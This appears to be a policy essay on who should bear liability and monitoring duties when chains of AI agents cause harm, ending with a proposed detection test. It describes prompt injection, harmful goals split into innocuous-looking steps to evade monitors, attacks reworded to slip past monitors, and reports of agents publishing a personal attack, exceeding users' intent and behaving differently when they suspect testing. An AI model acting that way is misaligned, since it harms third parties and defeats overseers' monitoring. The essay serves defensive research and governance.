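*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns, based on Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule under which one of them bears none of the loss encourages that party to spend too little on prevention. Identifying the least-cost avoider therefore doesn't show that everyone else should escape liability.

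### The orchestrator's developer

Srinivasan wants legislators who build on AB 316 to specify how companies should share liability when their agents combine without a human choosing this. She lists three options without picking one: joint and several liability, liability in proportion to fault, and a rebuttable presumption, under which the orchestrating agent's developer bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise.

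This would suit a case like the hospital's oxygen order. The patient does not know which services exchanged which numbers, whereas the developer wrote the program that chose the services and was the one who decided what the program would record. A developer who may have to prove its innocence also has a good reason to keep records.

Burgess reaches a similar conclusion. His argument that anyone downstream can refuse comes from promise theory, a way of analysing systems whose parts make their own decisions and cannot make promises for one another. The orchestrator receives every result, so Burgess calls it the focal point of responsibility, with a duty to protect the user and resolve any problems involving third parties.

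Burgess even expects the orchestrator to reject results that a tool misrepresents, which is a lot to ask of a program with no other source of information. He answers that a recipient can protect itself by using more than one supplier. For instance, the office assistant could have asked a second service to confirm the amount of oxygen.

These proposals do little when the wrongdoer runs the orchestrator, as the spies did in 2025. The presumption might also fall on someone who saw nothing. OpenClaw's creator, for example, had no part in the gym cancellation because other people run OpenClaw for themselves, but a court would start by presuming him responsible.

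A defender of Srinivasan's presumption could reply that OpenClaw's creator could rebut it by showing that the user had configured and run the program. Srinivasan also focuses mainly on harm from interactions between several companies' agents, and the law already makes a fraudster liable. But her presumption mostly determines who pays, and some other party would still have to stop a fraudster who doesn't intend to pay.

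### The model provider

The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. She added that companies that host and deploy the models may deserve some of the responsibility when their choices contribute to the harm.

Gabison and Xian explain the economic reasoning behind this view. Users may be unable to detect a dangerous defect in an agent, or to fix one they do detect. A lab can fix the model once for every orchestrator that uses it, including one that a fraudster runs.

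*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) argues that a lab is responsible for the risks it built into a model, to the extent that it knew about them or should have, even if it never chose the particular words that did the harm. The paper compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides, whose manufacturer sets how likely each result is without choosing any single roll.

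This argument works well when a model does something plainly wrong. Lior points out that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer that something was at fault without examining the software. A court could reason similarly about an agent that breaks into a booking system. But the argument doesn't help with the invoice fraud, where the letter shows no defect.

The lab also sees only part of what its customers are doing. According to Gabison and Xian, providers may resist liability because they cannot anticipate how customers will use their agents and so cannot measure their risk. Once legislators and courts have clarified who is liable, the lab and its customers could divide the risk by contract. Such a contract does little for the defrauded firm, which never signed it, but it could still improve prevention if it required the lab to pass on warnings and the office-assistant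 company to act on them.

Open-weight models are a harder problem because anyone can download one and run it on their own computers, where the developer sees no requests and cannot refuse any. Hilbert suggests that, with adequate warnings, responsibility for these models could move from the developer to the companies that deploy them and the people who use them. This is reasonable for an honest business that adapts an open model, but in the invoice fraud it moves responsibility to the fraudster.

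Before releasing an open-weight model, its developer can still train it to refuse obviously harmful requests, though users may be able to undo the training. A cloud company whose computers are rented to run the model might also be able to do some of the monitoring. Neither measure would let anyone see activity across many customers the way a model provider usually can.

### The tool provider

A tool provider is often the last party that can act before the harm happens. If a payment provider holds a transfer, the fraud fails no matter who ran the orchestrator or which model wrote the letter. The provider also doesn't need to understand the earlier steps, since a large payment to a new account may be enough reason to check.

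Current technical standards help a tool provider with part of this job. The Model Context Protocol relies on OAuth, a system for giving a program limited access to an account. A tool provider can use OAuth to confirm that a user authorised the agent. This check would not catch the invoice fraud, because the fraudster did authorise his agent.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) comes close to a case for giving tool providers the power to refuse. It models a bargain between a user, the company that supplies the agent, and a platform where the user has an account, such as a shop. It writes the expected harm from the agent as

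K(i) = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁i),

where i is what the agent's supplier invests in making it capable and compliant, ρ₀ is the expected harm without any investment, and ρ₁ measures how effectively investment reduces it.

The three parties divide the total gain, after subtracting K, according to how much each adds to the groups it could join. Under this formula, the agent's supplier receives only a third of the benefit of any reduction in harm. If an improvement would prevent $300,000 of harm, the supplier gains $100,000, so it would not pay $150,000 for the improvement on safety grounds alone. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the model includes harm to outsiders in the three parties' joint losses. The defrauded firm isn't part of the bargain, so without liability the three parties might ignore its loss entirely.

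There are reasons to let a platform refuse unsafe agents, but a platform with complete control could also block a good agent or demand a large share of its value, which would discourage companies from building agents. *Delegation Rights* therefore proposes "Certified Delegation," under which a platform could still refuse unsafe or non-compliant automation but could not arbitrarily exclude an agent that meets a verifiable safety standard and has the user's permission.

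Certification would probably have helped in the gym case, because a standard could include a test of whether an agent respects other customers' bookings. It would do less against the invoice fraud, because the fraudster's agent could keep proper logs, stay within its permissions and pass every test while acting on false information he gave it.

A general duty on tool providers would also interfere with legitimate use. An email company that held every notice of changed bank details would delay many honest ones, and it usually has less information than the payment provider about whether money is about to move. The duty makes most sense for tools whose effects are hard to reverse, and for checks the provider can make without knowing the whole task.

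### The user

Burgess gives the user final responsibility because only the user knows why they want the task done, and because an honest user can limit an agent's permissions or decide not to use one.

Krook suggests a stricter version, based on the UK's Animals Act 1971. The user would be the agent's "keeper", responsible for it as the keeper of a dangerous animal is. Users would be liable if they knew the agent was dangerous, perhaps because it lacked safeguards, and lost control of it, even if they intended no harm.

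Placing responsibility on the user can also protect a careful developer. *Operational Agency* argues that when a user deliberately gets around strong and reasonable safeguards, the developer may not be liable for what follows, unless it could reasonably have foreseen the misuse. That exception might well apply to an office assistant that writes about bank details, because lying about one's identity seems an obvious way to misuse it.

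The worst users, such as the spies, are the hardest to hold accountable, so a duty on the user is not enough for them. Someone who can stop them must also have a duty to do so.

Innocent users are a different problem. Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent agreed to the Davos sponsorship, paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Krook concedes that if an agent misbehaves only rarely and unpredictably, its user may have no way of knowing it is dangerous.

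One proposal is to limit the user's duty to choices the user can understand. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority takes roughly this approach in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which advises organisations to tell users what an agent can do, what data it can reach and what the users are responsible for. The framework also recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as payments.

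Approval works only if people read what they are approving. IMDA suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide, since very few rejections or changes, or very quick decisions, may mean that they are approving everything. Relying on approval may also be unfair. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* objects that the person who approves the last step can be liable while the designer of the faulty memory system that caused the error is not.

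Organisations can do more than individuals to prevent harmful combinations. In one of IMDA's case studies, the drug company MSD by default confines each agent built into a supplier's software to that supplier's own system. The supplier may have tested its agent thoroughly there, but not in combination with other companies' systems. This restriction is crude because it also blocks many useful combinations, but it doesn't require anyone to recognise the harm in advance.

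### Dividing responsibility among the parties

Reed and colleagues argue against holding a single party responsible. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them. Companies that adapt the models know their own industry, and users know their own plans, but neither may know about the weaknesses the developer found. Making one of them answer for everything would punish it for things it didn't know about or control.

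They would instead allocate responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. Their proposal covers businesses that are already regulated, such as banks, and would keep the business that uses the AI as the main responsible party. The other three factors would make its suppliers partly responsible even if they contributed little.

UK financial regulation shows how this might work. The Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource services to ensure their suppliers disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and give access to relevant data and premises. This led suppliers to offer special terms to financial customers. Since 2025, the Treasury has also been able to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. Designated suppliers must assess themselves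 every year and take part in incident-response tests.

Such rules could make an AI company share information it would otherwise keep confidential. The rules are less promising for a small email or search provider, whose failure would not threaten the financial system. Reed and colleagues also point out that if every national regulator extended its rules to the same AI company, the rules could overlap or conflict.

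The four factors can point to different parties. In the invoice fraud, the fraudster has the knowledge, the office-assistant company has most of the control, and the payment provider may have the best chance of preventing the loss. Somebody has to decide how much weight each factor gets, which is a more basic difficulty than measuring the shares.

Reed and colleagues recognise that relying on knowledge also rewards companies for not looking. Their fourth factor partly addresses this, because a regulator could ask what a company was capable of finding out. A company that could easily have compared its accounts but chose not to would then gain nothing from its ignorance.

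Hilbert instead describes an AI system as five layers of human decisions: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and what people do once they can see the results. Each party's share of responsibility depends on how specific its intentions were and whether it could foresee the kind of harm that followed. He would use joint and several liability where nobody can separate the contributions.

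His approach assigns blame sensibly in the invoice fraud, since the fraudster's intention was by far the most specific. But it gives the payment provider very little responsibility, even though holding the payment may be the best way to stop the fraud. A party's share of the blame can thus be very different from its ability to prevent the harm.

Hilbert also mentions compensation schemes that don't depend on finding someone at fault. The United States taxes each dose of vaccine to compensate people who may have been injured by it, and about 60% of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government doesn't conclude that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar charge on agent services could repay the defrauded firm without a long dispute over how much each party owes. But if every provider paid the same charge regardless of its safety record, providers would have little added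 reason to prevent harm.

### Dividing responsibility by type of interaction

Yao starts from the relationship between the user's plan and what the agent did. He distinguishes three types of interaction, one of which has two forms.

| Type of interaction | Yao's example | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use: a person controls each step | An ordinary search query | Ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply |
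| Collaborative planning: a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the method | Heyneman's sponsorship | Mainly the developer or deployer, if the agent could make major commitments without asking |
| Collaborative planning: the AI advises and a person acts | Lawyers who filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented | The lawyers if the system clearly told them to check; the developer may share liability if it hid the uncertainty |
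| Autonomous drift: the agent replaces the user's goal with another | A companion chatbot that begins to encourage self-harm | The developer, under strict liability |

To decide which type applies, a court would use the record of the interaction to answer four questions about the harmful step:

1. Had a person set an overall goal?
2. Do the agent's recorded subgoals and actions connect that goal to the step, as means to an end?
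3. Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example because it was irreversible or affected somebody else?

The court would classify individual steps rather than the whole incident, because the type can change partway through. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had asked it to fix software bugs and blog about the work, which counts as collaborative planning. Yao thinks the agent moved towards drift when it wrote the attack. Publishing the attack without review then raised the same question as Heyneman's sponsorship, whether the agent should have asked first.

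Judged by these questions, the agent in the Australian gym case had not drifted, because it was still pursuing its user's goal. On Yao's approach, the main issue is why the agent could affect another customer without asking its user. It is still unclear how much of the answer concerns OpenClaw's developer and how much the user, who configured the program himself.

Yao's framework works best when the user's and the agent's goals differ, because asking the user to confirm an action protects the user from the agent. In the invoice fraud, the fraudster set the goal and every step served it, so he would approve the letter if the assistant asked, and the firm would still be unprotected. The framework correctly makes him responsible, but it gives the other companies little guidance.

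A redesigned safeguard could require the agent, for some high-risk steps, to get confirmation from the person it might harm or from someone with independent knowledge. In this example, that would be the supplier. Yao doesn't propose this, but it fits his general principle that developers should add proportionate checks where they can foresee a serious risk. He also accepts that strict liability, compulsory insurance or a no-fault fund may be necessary when the responsible party cannot pay.

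### Records and agent identity

Each of these proposals needs evidence of what happened. Without records, a developer could not rebut a presumption, and a court could not answer Yao's four questions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as uncertain whether existing liability law can handle harm from AI, partly because harm is hard to trace to particular design choices.

Srinivasan would require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. She would also require each agent to have an identity that others can verify, because a log is of little use if nobody can connect the agent to a company. Part of the technology already exists. OpenTelemetry, which publishes common formats for software records, has formats for tracing an agent's decisions and tool calls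 through a chain of programs.

The company that keeps the log may be the one it would incriminate. Yao would therefore require records that reveal any tampering. If important entries were missing, the court could assume that they would have hurt the company, or make the company prove it had taken care. This puts useful pressure on an honest company, but none on a fraudster who runs his own orchestrator and deletes everything.

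Singapore has gone furthest in giving organisations practical advice. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a government announcement of 22 January, calls the framework the first of its kind in the world. The version IMDA published in May recommends giving each agent a unique identity and linking it to a person, a department or a supervising agent. As a rule of thumb, it says, people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. It advises organisations that use outside agents or tools to clarify each side's obligations by contract and to look for features such as logs of tool calls. If these are missing, it recommends considering another supplier or limiting what the agent can do.

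In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. They ask how an agent could prove its authority, convey what it intends to do, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. They also ask how to judge how sensitive information becomes once an agent has combined it from several sources, which is close to the problem of harmless steps that together cause harm.

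The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The initial project would cover agents inside an organisation, where they are easier to control and observe. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work, but those are the agents that the companies in the invoice fraud would need to identify.

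Even a complete system of identities would not reveal a task's purpose, so it would mainly help with investigating harm afterwards. If all four companies recorded the same reference number for a task, an investigator could join their logs even if the companies had not pooled their customers' data beforehand. A fraudster could prevent this by starting a new task for each step, unless the companies could also link those tasks to one verified person.

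### Where the proposals really differ

Much of the disagreement depends on who usually runs the orchestrator when an agent causes harm. If it is usually run by an honest company, a presumption against the orchestrator's developer makes sense, because that developer can often build in checks and keep the best records. If wrongdoers usually run their own orchestrators, the presumption protects very few people, and the case for placing duties on model and tool providers is much stronger.

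The case for having the model provider detect and refuse harmful tasks depends on how often those tasks leave a pattern in its customers' requests. It also depends on whether a wrongdoer it refuses can get equally good help elsewhere. Such help is easy to find for a routine letter but may be much harder to find for a difficult break-in.

Tool providers need to know how much harm they do by delaying a legitimate step. A day's delay may matter little for an invoice due in a month but a great deal for someone buying medicine. The cost of checking matters too. In the earlier calculation, calling about every request would have made sense if a call had cost less than $4.

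The proposals treat a user who requested or knowingly approved the harmful step very differently from one whose agent chose it overnight. Krook would also consider whether the user had reason to think the agent was dangerous, while Yao would look more closely at whether the developer had given the user a real chance to refuse.

People who agree on all these facts could still disagree about who should pay when everyone took reasonable care. Hilbert's pooled funds would compensate the harmed firm, whereas a system based only on fault would leave it with the loss.

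## A test for assigning the duty

Researchers could settle some of these disagreements by experiment, for instance by measuring how many harmful tasks a model provider can recognise from its own records. Two works from 2026 come close to such an experiment. One scores monitors on how well and how early they detect misuse, and the other offers a formula for dividing responsibility among the parties behind an agent.

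### A benchmark for the timing of alarms

In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues published about 6,200 synthetic records of an AI agent working with a user and tools. The records cover two kinds of misuse. In the decomposition track, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that look harmless. In the injection track, the user is honest, but a tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction, such as an email that tells the agent to send money.

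The decomposition track has 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones, plus a harder version of the harmful tasks with unrelated harmless requests mixed in. It also has 1,644 "refusal twins," which copy a harmful task up to a point where the agent refuses to continue. The injection track has 2,828 records. The agent obeys the attacker's instruction in 1,881 and ignores it in the other 947.

Pramod and colleagues score each monitor in three ways:

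- **AUC** is the chance that the monitor rates a random harmful record as more suspicious than a random harmless one.
- **Recall** is the share of harmful records it flags while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones.
- **Interval credit** is the share of harmful records in which its first alarm falls inside the "harm window," which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the overall goal.

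In one 72-message record, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a company's staff a fake security notice, and at message 68 it emails the company's financial data to the attacker. A first alarm between those messages earns credit. An alarm at message 14, when the agent is only drafting the notice, is too early, and one at message 71 is too late.

With Google's Gemma 4 as the monitoring model, the set-up with the highest recall caught 96% of the harmful decomposition tasks, but at best it raised its first alarm inside the window in 17% of them. The set-up with the best timing did so in 50%. These figures somewhat overstate performance because the researchers chose the alarm thresholds using the same records they scored.

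Most of the badly timed alarms were early, which is not always a fault. Of the 21 early alarms the researchers examined, 18 flagged preparation (such as drafting a forged document), two flagged steps that were already harmful, and only one had no good reason behind it. An alarm during preparation might help a company decide whether to refuse a step.

The benchmark compares monitors that read the whole conversation, only the agent's latest message, or only what the user and the tools sent. Pramod and colleagues describe a tool that sees only its own exchanges with the agent, and a company that can watch only the agents it controls, but they did not test what a monitor could catch from either position. They suggest the orchestrator's record as the natural place to watch when somebody spreads a task over several agents.

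### A formula for responsibility

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, argue that nobody can assign responsibility for an agent's harm without provenance, meaning a record that traces each step to a component and to the party behind it. They define the causal contribution of a party p to a harm ω as

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ],

where τ is the sequence of events that actually happened and τ₋ₚ is the same sequence with p's relevant decisions removed or neutralised. A party's share of responsibility is proportional to κ if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero if it could not. The standard is what a well-informed company in the same role would have anticipated, so a company gains nothing by keeping itself ignorant. Whatever the parties do not bear goes to institutions, such as standards bodies, that could have closed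 the gap and failed to.

Suppose the invoice fraud, as it happened, had a 90% chance of succeeding. Without the fraudster the chance would have been zero, so his κ is 0.9. If proper identity checks by the payment provider would have lowered the chance to 60%, its κ is 0.3. The search company's κ is close to zero because the fraudster could have used another search engine. The search company also could not have foreseen the fraud. If institutions bear nothing, the fraudster's share is 75% and the payment provider's is 25%. If institutions bear a fifth, the shares fall to 60% and 20%. The formula does not determine how much institutions should bear.

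It also faces the polluted stream problem, in which waste from any eight of the ten factories is enough to kill the fish. If any one factory were removed, the fish would still die, so every factory's κ is zero and institutions would bear all the responsibility.

Hu and colleagues also trained monitors on the logs of agents doing web browsing, customer service and other tasks. The monitors were much better than chance at predicting that an agent was about to fail. The researchers then suggested who might answer for particular warning signs. For example, they linked badly aimed search queries to the developer of the agent's search skill, and a detour to an outside search engine to the platform's operator.

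These links are the researchers' own interpretations. The monitors were predicting failure at the assigned task, so an agent that carried out the invoice fraud perfectly would count as a success.

The formula measures how much difference a party made, and the benchmark measures how soon a monitor noticed. Neither measures whether a particular party, with only the information it has, could recognise the harm in time to refuse.

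### The proposed design

The test proposed here is new, and nobody has run it. Its closest precedent comes from banking. In *Project Hertha*, the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and the Bank of England simulated 1.8 million bank accounts and 2,000 money-laundering schemes. The banks' model used everything the banks knew about their own customers. The payment system's model used transfers between all the banks, but only their time, amount, purpose and coded identities. Each model flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts. The banks' model identified 44% of the illicit accounts, and the payment system's model identified 39%. When the banks also used the payment system's risk scores, they identified 49%.

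The project counted the accounts found, without measuring whether anyone could still have stopped the money, and it assumed no change in who was responsible for what. A test for agent pipelines would add both questions. It would have five steps:

1. Pair each harmful composite with a harmless one built from the same steps. For the invoice fraud, the harmless twin is a supplier that really has changed banks.
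2. Show each party's monitor only what that party would see in practice, including its own account records.
3. Pool the parties' views in every possible combination. Three parties make seven combinations, and the orchestrator and four services in the invoice fraud make 31.
4. Set the same false-positive rate for every combination, such as 1% of harmless tasks, and measure recall at that rate.
5. Count a harmful composite as caught only if the alarm comes while at least one party in the combination can still refuse its step.

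The twins keep a monitor from scoring well by relying on an irrelevant cue, such as the length of a record, which Hu and Wang showed could give an attack away. They also found that one of their monitors rated honest computer code as more suspicious than a disguised attack, which a test without honest code would have hidden. The two members of a pair must still differ in some fact, such as whether the sender is the supplier. If no party's view contains any trace of that fact, no combination of views will do better than guessing. That result would be useful because it would show that the money should be spent on telephoning suppliers rather than on monitors.

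Every combination should also use the same kind of monitor. In the earlier Project Aurora, BIS reported that pooled analysis detected up to three times as much money laundering in complex schemes as separate institutions did, and cut false positives by up to 80%. But the separate institutions used older, rule-based systems, so some of the gain may have come from better technology.

Parties can pool information without handing over customers' records. In Project Hertha, the payment system gave the banks only risk scores and related information. Banks did better when they trained their own models to use those scores than when they took the higher of the two scores for each account. The proposed test could compare sharing scores with sharing full records to measure how much detection is lost under the more private arrangement.

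The deadline in the last step differs by party. A search company must decide before it answers the query, and a payment provider before it releases the money. A model provider that becomes suspicious an hour after writing the letter is too late to refuse. Its warning still counts when combined with what the payment provider knows, as long as the money has not moved.

### A worked example

Suppose the test involves a model provider (M), an orchestrator (O) and a tool provider (T), and gives these invented results:

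| Views available | Recall |
|---|---|
| M | 0.2 |
| O | 0.6 |
| T | 0.1 |
| M and O | 0.7 |
| M and T | 0.5 |
| O and T | 0.7 |
| All three | 0.8 |

M and T would catch at most 30% of the harmful tasks between them if they worked alone, but they catch 50% when they pool what they see. M and O overlap slightly, since they catch 70% together and their separate figures add up to 80%.

One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) traces it to a 1953 paper by Shapley and describes it as the unique fair division rule for cooperative games. It is the only rule that meets a particular set of fairness conditions. For example, parties that always add the same amount must receive the same credit, and a party that never adds anything must receive none.

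A party's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to recall when the parties join one at a time, taken over all the possible orders of joining.

| Order of joining | M adds | O adds | T adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, O, T | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| M, T, O | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| O, M, T | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| O, T, M | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| T, M, O | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| T, O, M | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Average** | **0.183** | **0.483** | **0.133** |

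Apart from rounding, the three averages add up to 0.8, the recall of all three together. The method also works for the polluted stream. The eighth factory to join kills the fish, and each factory has a one in ten chance of being eighth, so each receives a tenth of the responsibility.

Researchers already use these methods to score how much each agent in a team contributed to its output. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to alter the system, run it again and compare the results. Applying the method to detection should take less computation, because the task has to run only once. Researchers can then show the same record to different monitors with different parts hidden.

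The Shapley value leaves out the cost of monitoring, so it does not settle who should have the duty to monitor. Suppose these harmful tasks cause $10 million in losses a year, catching a task prevents its whole loss, and monitoring costs M $1.5 million, O $1 million and T $0.5 million.

| Who monitors | Losses prevented | Cost of monitoring | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | $2 million | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
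| O | $6 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| T | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| M and O | $7 million | $2.5 million | $4.5 million |
| M and T | $5 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| O and T | $7 million | $1.5 million | $5.5 million |
| All three | $8 million | $3 million | $5 million |

The best set is O and T, with a net gain of $5.5 million, even though M has a higher Shapley value than T. M's Shapley value is high mainly because M prevents so much loss when only T is already monitoring. Once O and T are both monitoring, adding M would prevent only another $1 million of losses at a cost of $1.5 million. A rule that gave the duty to every party whose Shapley value was worth more than its costs would wrongly include M, since 0.183 of $10 million is $1.83 million. The least-cost avoider can therefore be a pair of companies, and finding it requires comparing whole sets.

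If the wrongdoer runs the orchestrator, O is no longer a candidate for the duty. The best choice is then to assign it to M and T together, for a net gain of $3 million. Assigning it to only one of them would gain just $0.5 million unless the other had to cooperate.

Legislators usually have to assign duties without knowing which situation will arise. Let s be the share of the losses caused by wrongdoers who run their own orchestrators, and suppose the costs of monitoring stay the same. The net gains, in millions of dollars, are then:

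- O and T: 5.5 − 6s
- all three: 5 − 3s
- M and T: 3

The duty to monitor should fall on O and T if s is below one sixth, on all three parties if s is between one sixth and two thirds, and on M and T alone if s is above two thirds. The dispute over who usually runs the orchestrator would then be about the value of s, which investigators could estimate from past cases.

The computing that monitoring requires would need measuring too, since it depends heavily on how a monitor works. Pramod and colleagues point out that a monitor may reread the whole conversation each time a new message arrives. For a conversation of 72 equally long messages, that means processing 2,628 messages instead of 72. They also found that asking one model to reason step by step before scoring made it write 38 to 113 times as much text, and its accuracy fell slightly.

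### Threats to validity

Invented tasks may contain clues that real ones lack. A single model wrote nearly everything in Pramod and colleagues' decomposition records, including the tools' replies, and it had been given the harmful goal. To test whether this made the attacks easier to detect, the researchers rewrote 50 harmful records without giving the model the goal. Their monitor flagged 40 of the new versions, compared with 42 of the originals, which suggests that this particular clue made little difference. Records of real frauds would be better evidence, but investigators would need to collect them from several companies, and the test would include only frauds that somebody had already noticed.

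The number of cases also matters, because with only 100 harmless twins, a 1% limit on false positives would allow a single false alarm. Many monitors also cannot operate at such a low rate. Five of the six main combinations of monitor and track that Pramod and colleagues examined with Gemma 4 had no usable threshold even at a 2% limit.

An agent that suspects it is being tested might refuse a harmful step that it would take for a real customer, or take one that it would otherwise refuse. In the UK AI Security Institute's reconstruction of its July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated. Testing monitors on stored records of real work would avoid much of this problem, but monitors are often language models too, and one that detects an unusual number of frauds might become quicker to raise the alarm. Harmful cases should therefore be rare in the test, and the alarm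 threshold should be set using separate harmless traffic.

When a test uses stored records, attackers cannot respond to the monitor. Pramod and colleagues had a model reword 40 flagged records in each track to get past a monitor while preserving the harm, and it never succeeded with more than five. But the model could not change the actions the agent had already taken. They contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks designed to evade monitoring, where a Claude Opus 4.6 monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials. In a realistic test, the organisers would pay people to attack each combination of monitors and would report recall before and after. They should keep the successful attacks private, because publishing them would teach fraudsters how to divide their work.

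Attackers can also respond to the duty. If the law made O and T responsible, fraudsters would have a reason to run their own orchestrators. In the worked example, recall would fall to T's 0.1 if they all switched. The two companies would then be spending $1.5 million a year to prevent $1 million in losses, so the set that works best against today's fraudsters would become worse than no monitoring. Assigning the duty to M and T would still produce a net gain of $3 million. A legislator who expects fraudsters to switch quickly should give more weight to the parties they cannot easily replace.

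The worked example leaves out the cost of delays to lawful users. If a million harmless tasks pass through the pipeline each year, a 1% false-positive rate would hold up 10,000 of them. At $100 per delay, the loss is $1 million, which would reduce the net gain from O and T to $4.5 million and make monitoring by M or T alone not worth its cost. Using the same figure for every delay assumes they are all equally bad, but a question from the office assistant is usually a smaller nuisance than a frozen payment. The test should therefore report the cost of each party's refusals separately.

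The average false-positive rate can also hide who is wrongly flagged most often. Pramod and colleagues set their monitors to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless records. On most models, the monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the refusal twins in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step. Similarly, a monitor that rarely flags ordinary users might flag half of the suppliers that really have changed banks. The false-positive rate should therefore apply to the harmless twins as well as to ordinary traffic.

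The hardest step is showing that a party that can detect harm ought to pay for it. In the example, $2 million of losses remain even if all three parties monitor. Dividing that sum by Shapley value would charge O about $1.2 million, M $460,000 and T $330,000, although each had done everything required of it. This rule would also reward a company for building a worse monitor, since its measured contribution would fall. The test can avoid the second problem by measuring what a competent monitor could detect from the company's position, regardless of which monitor the company uses.

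It cannot avoid the first, because a company is not partly guilty of a wrong just because it was well placed to notice it. It would be fairer to use the results to decide who must monitor, and to make a company pay when it neglects that duty and a loss follows. The remaining $2 million would need a separate rule, such as a compensation fund. The results might even justify paying the monitors, since O and T would be spending $1.5 million a year to save other people $7 million.
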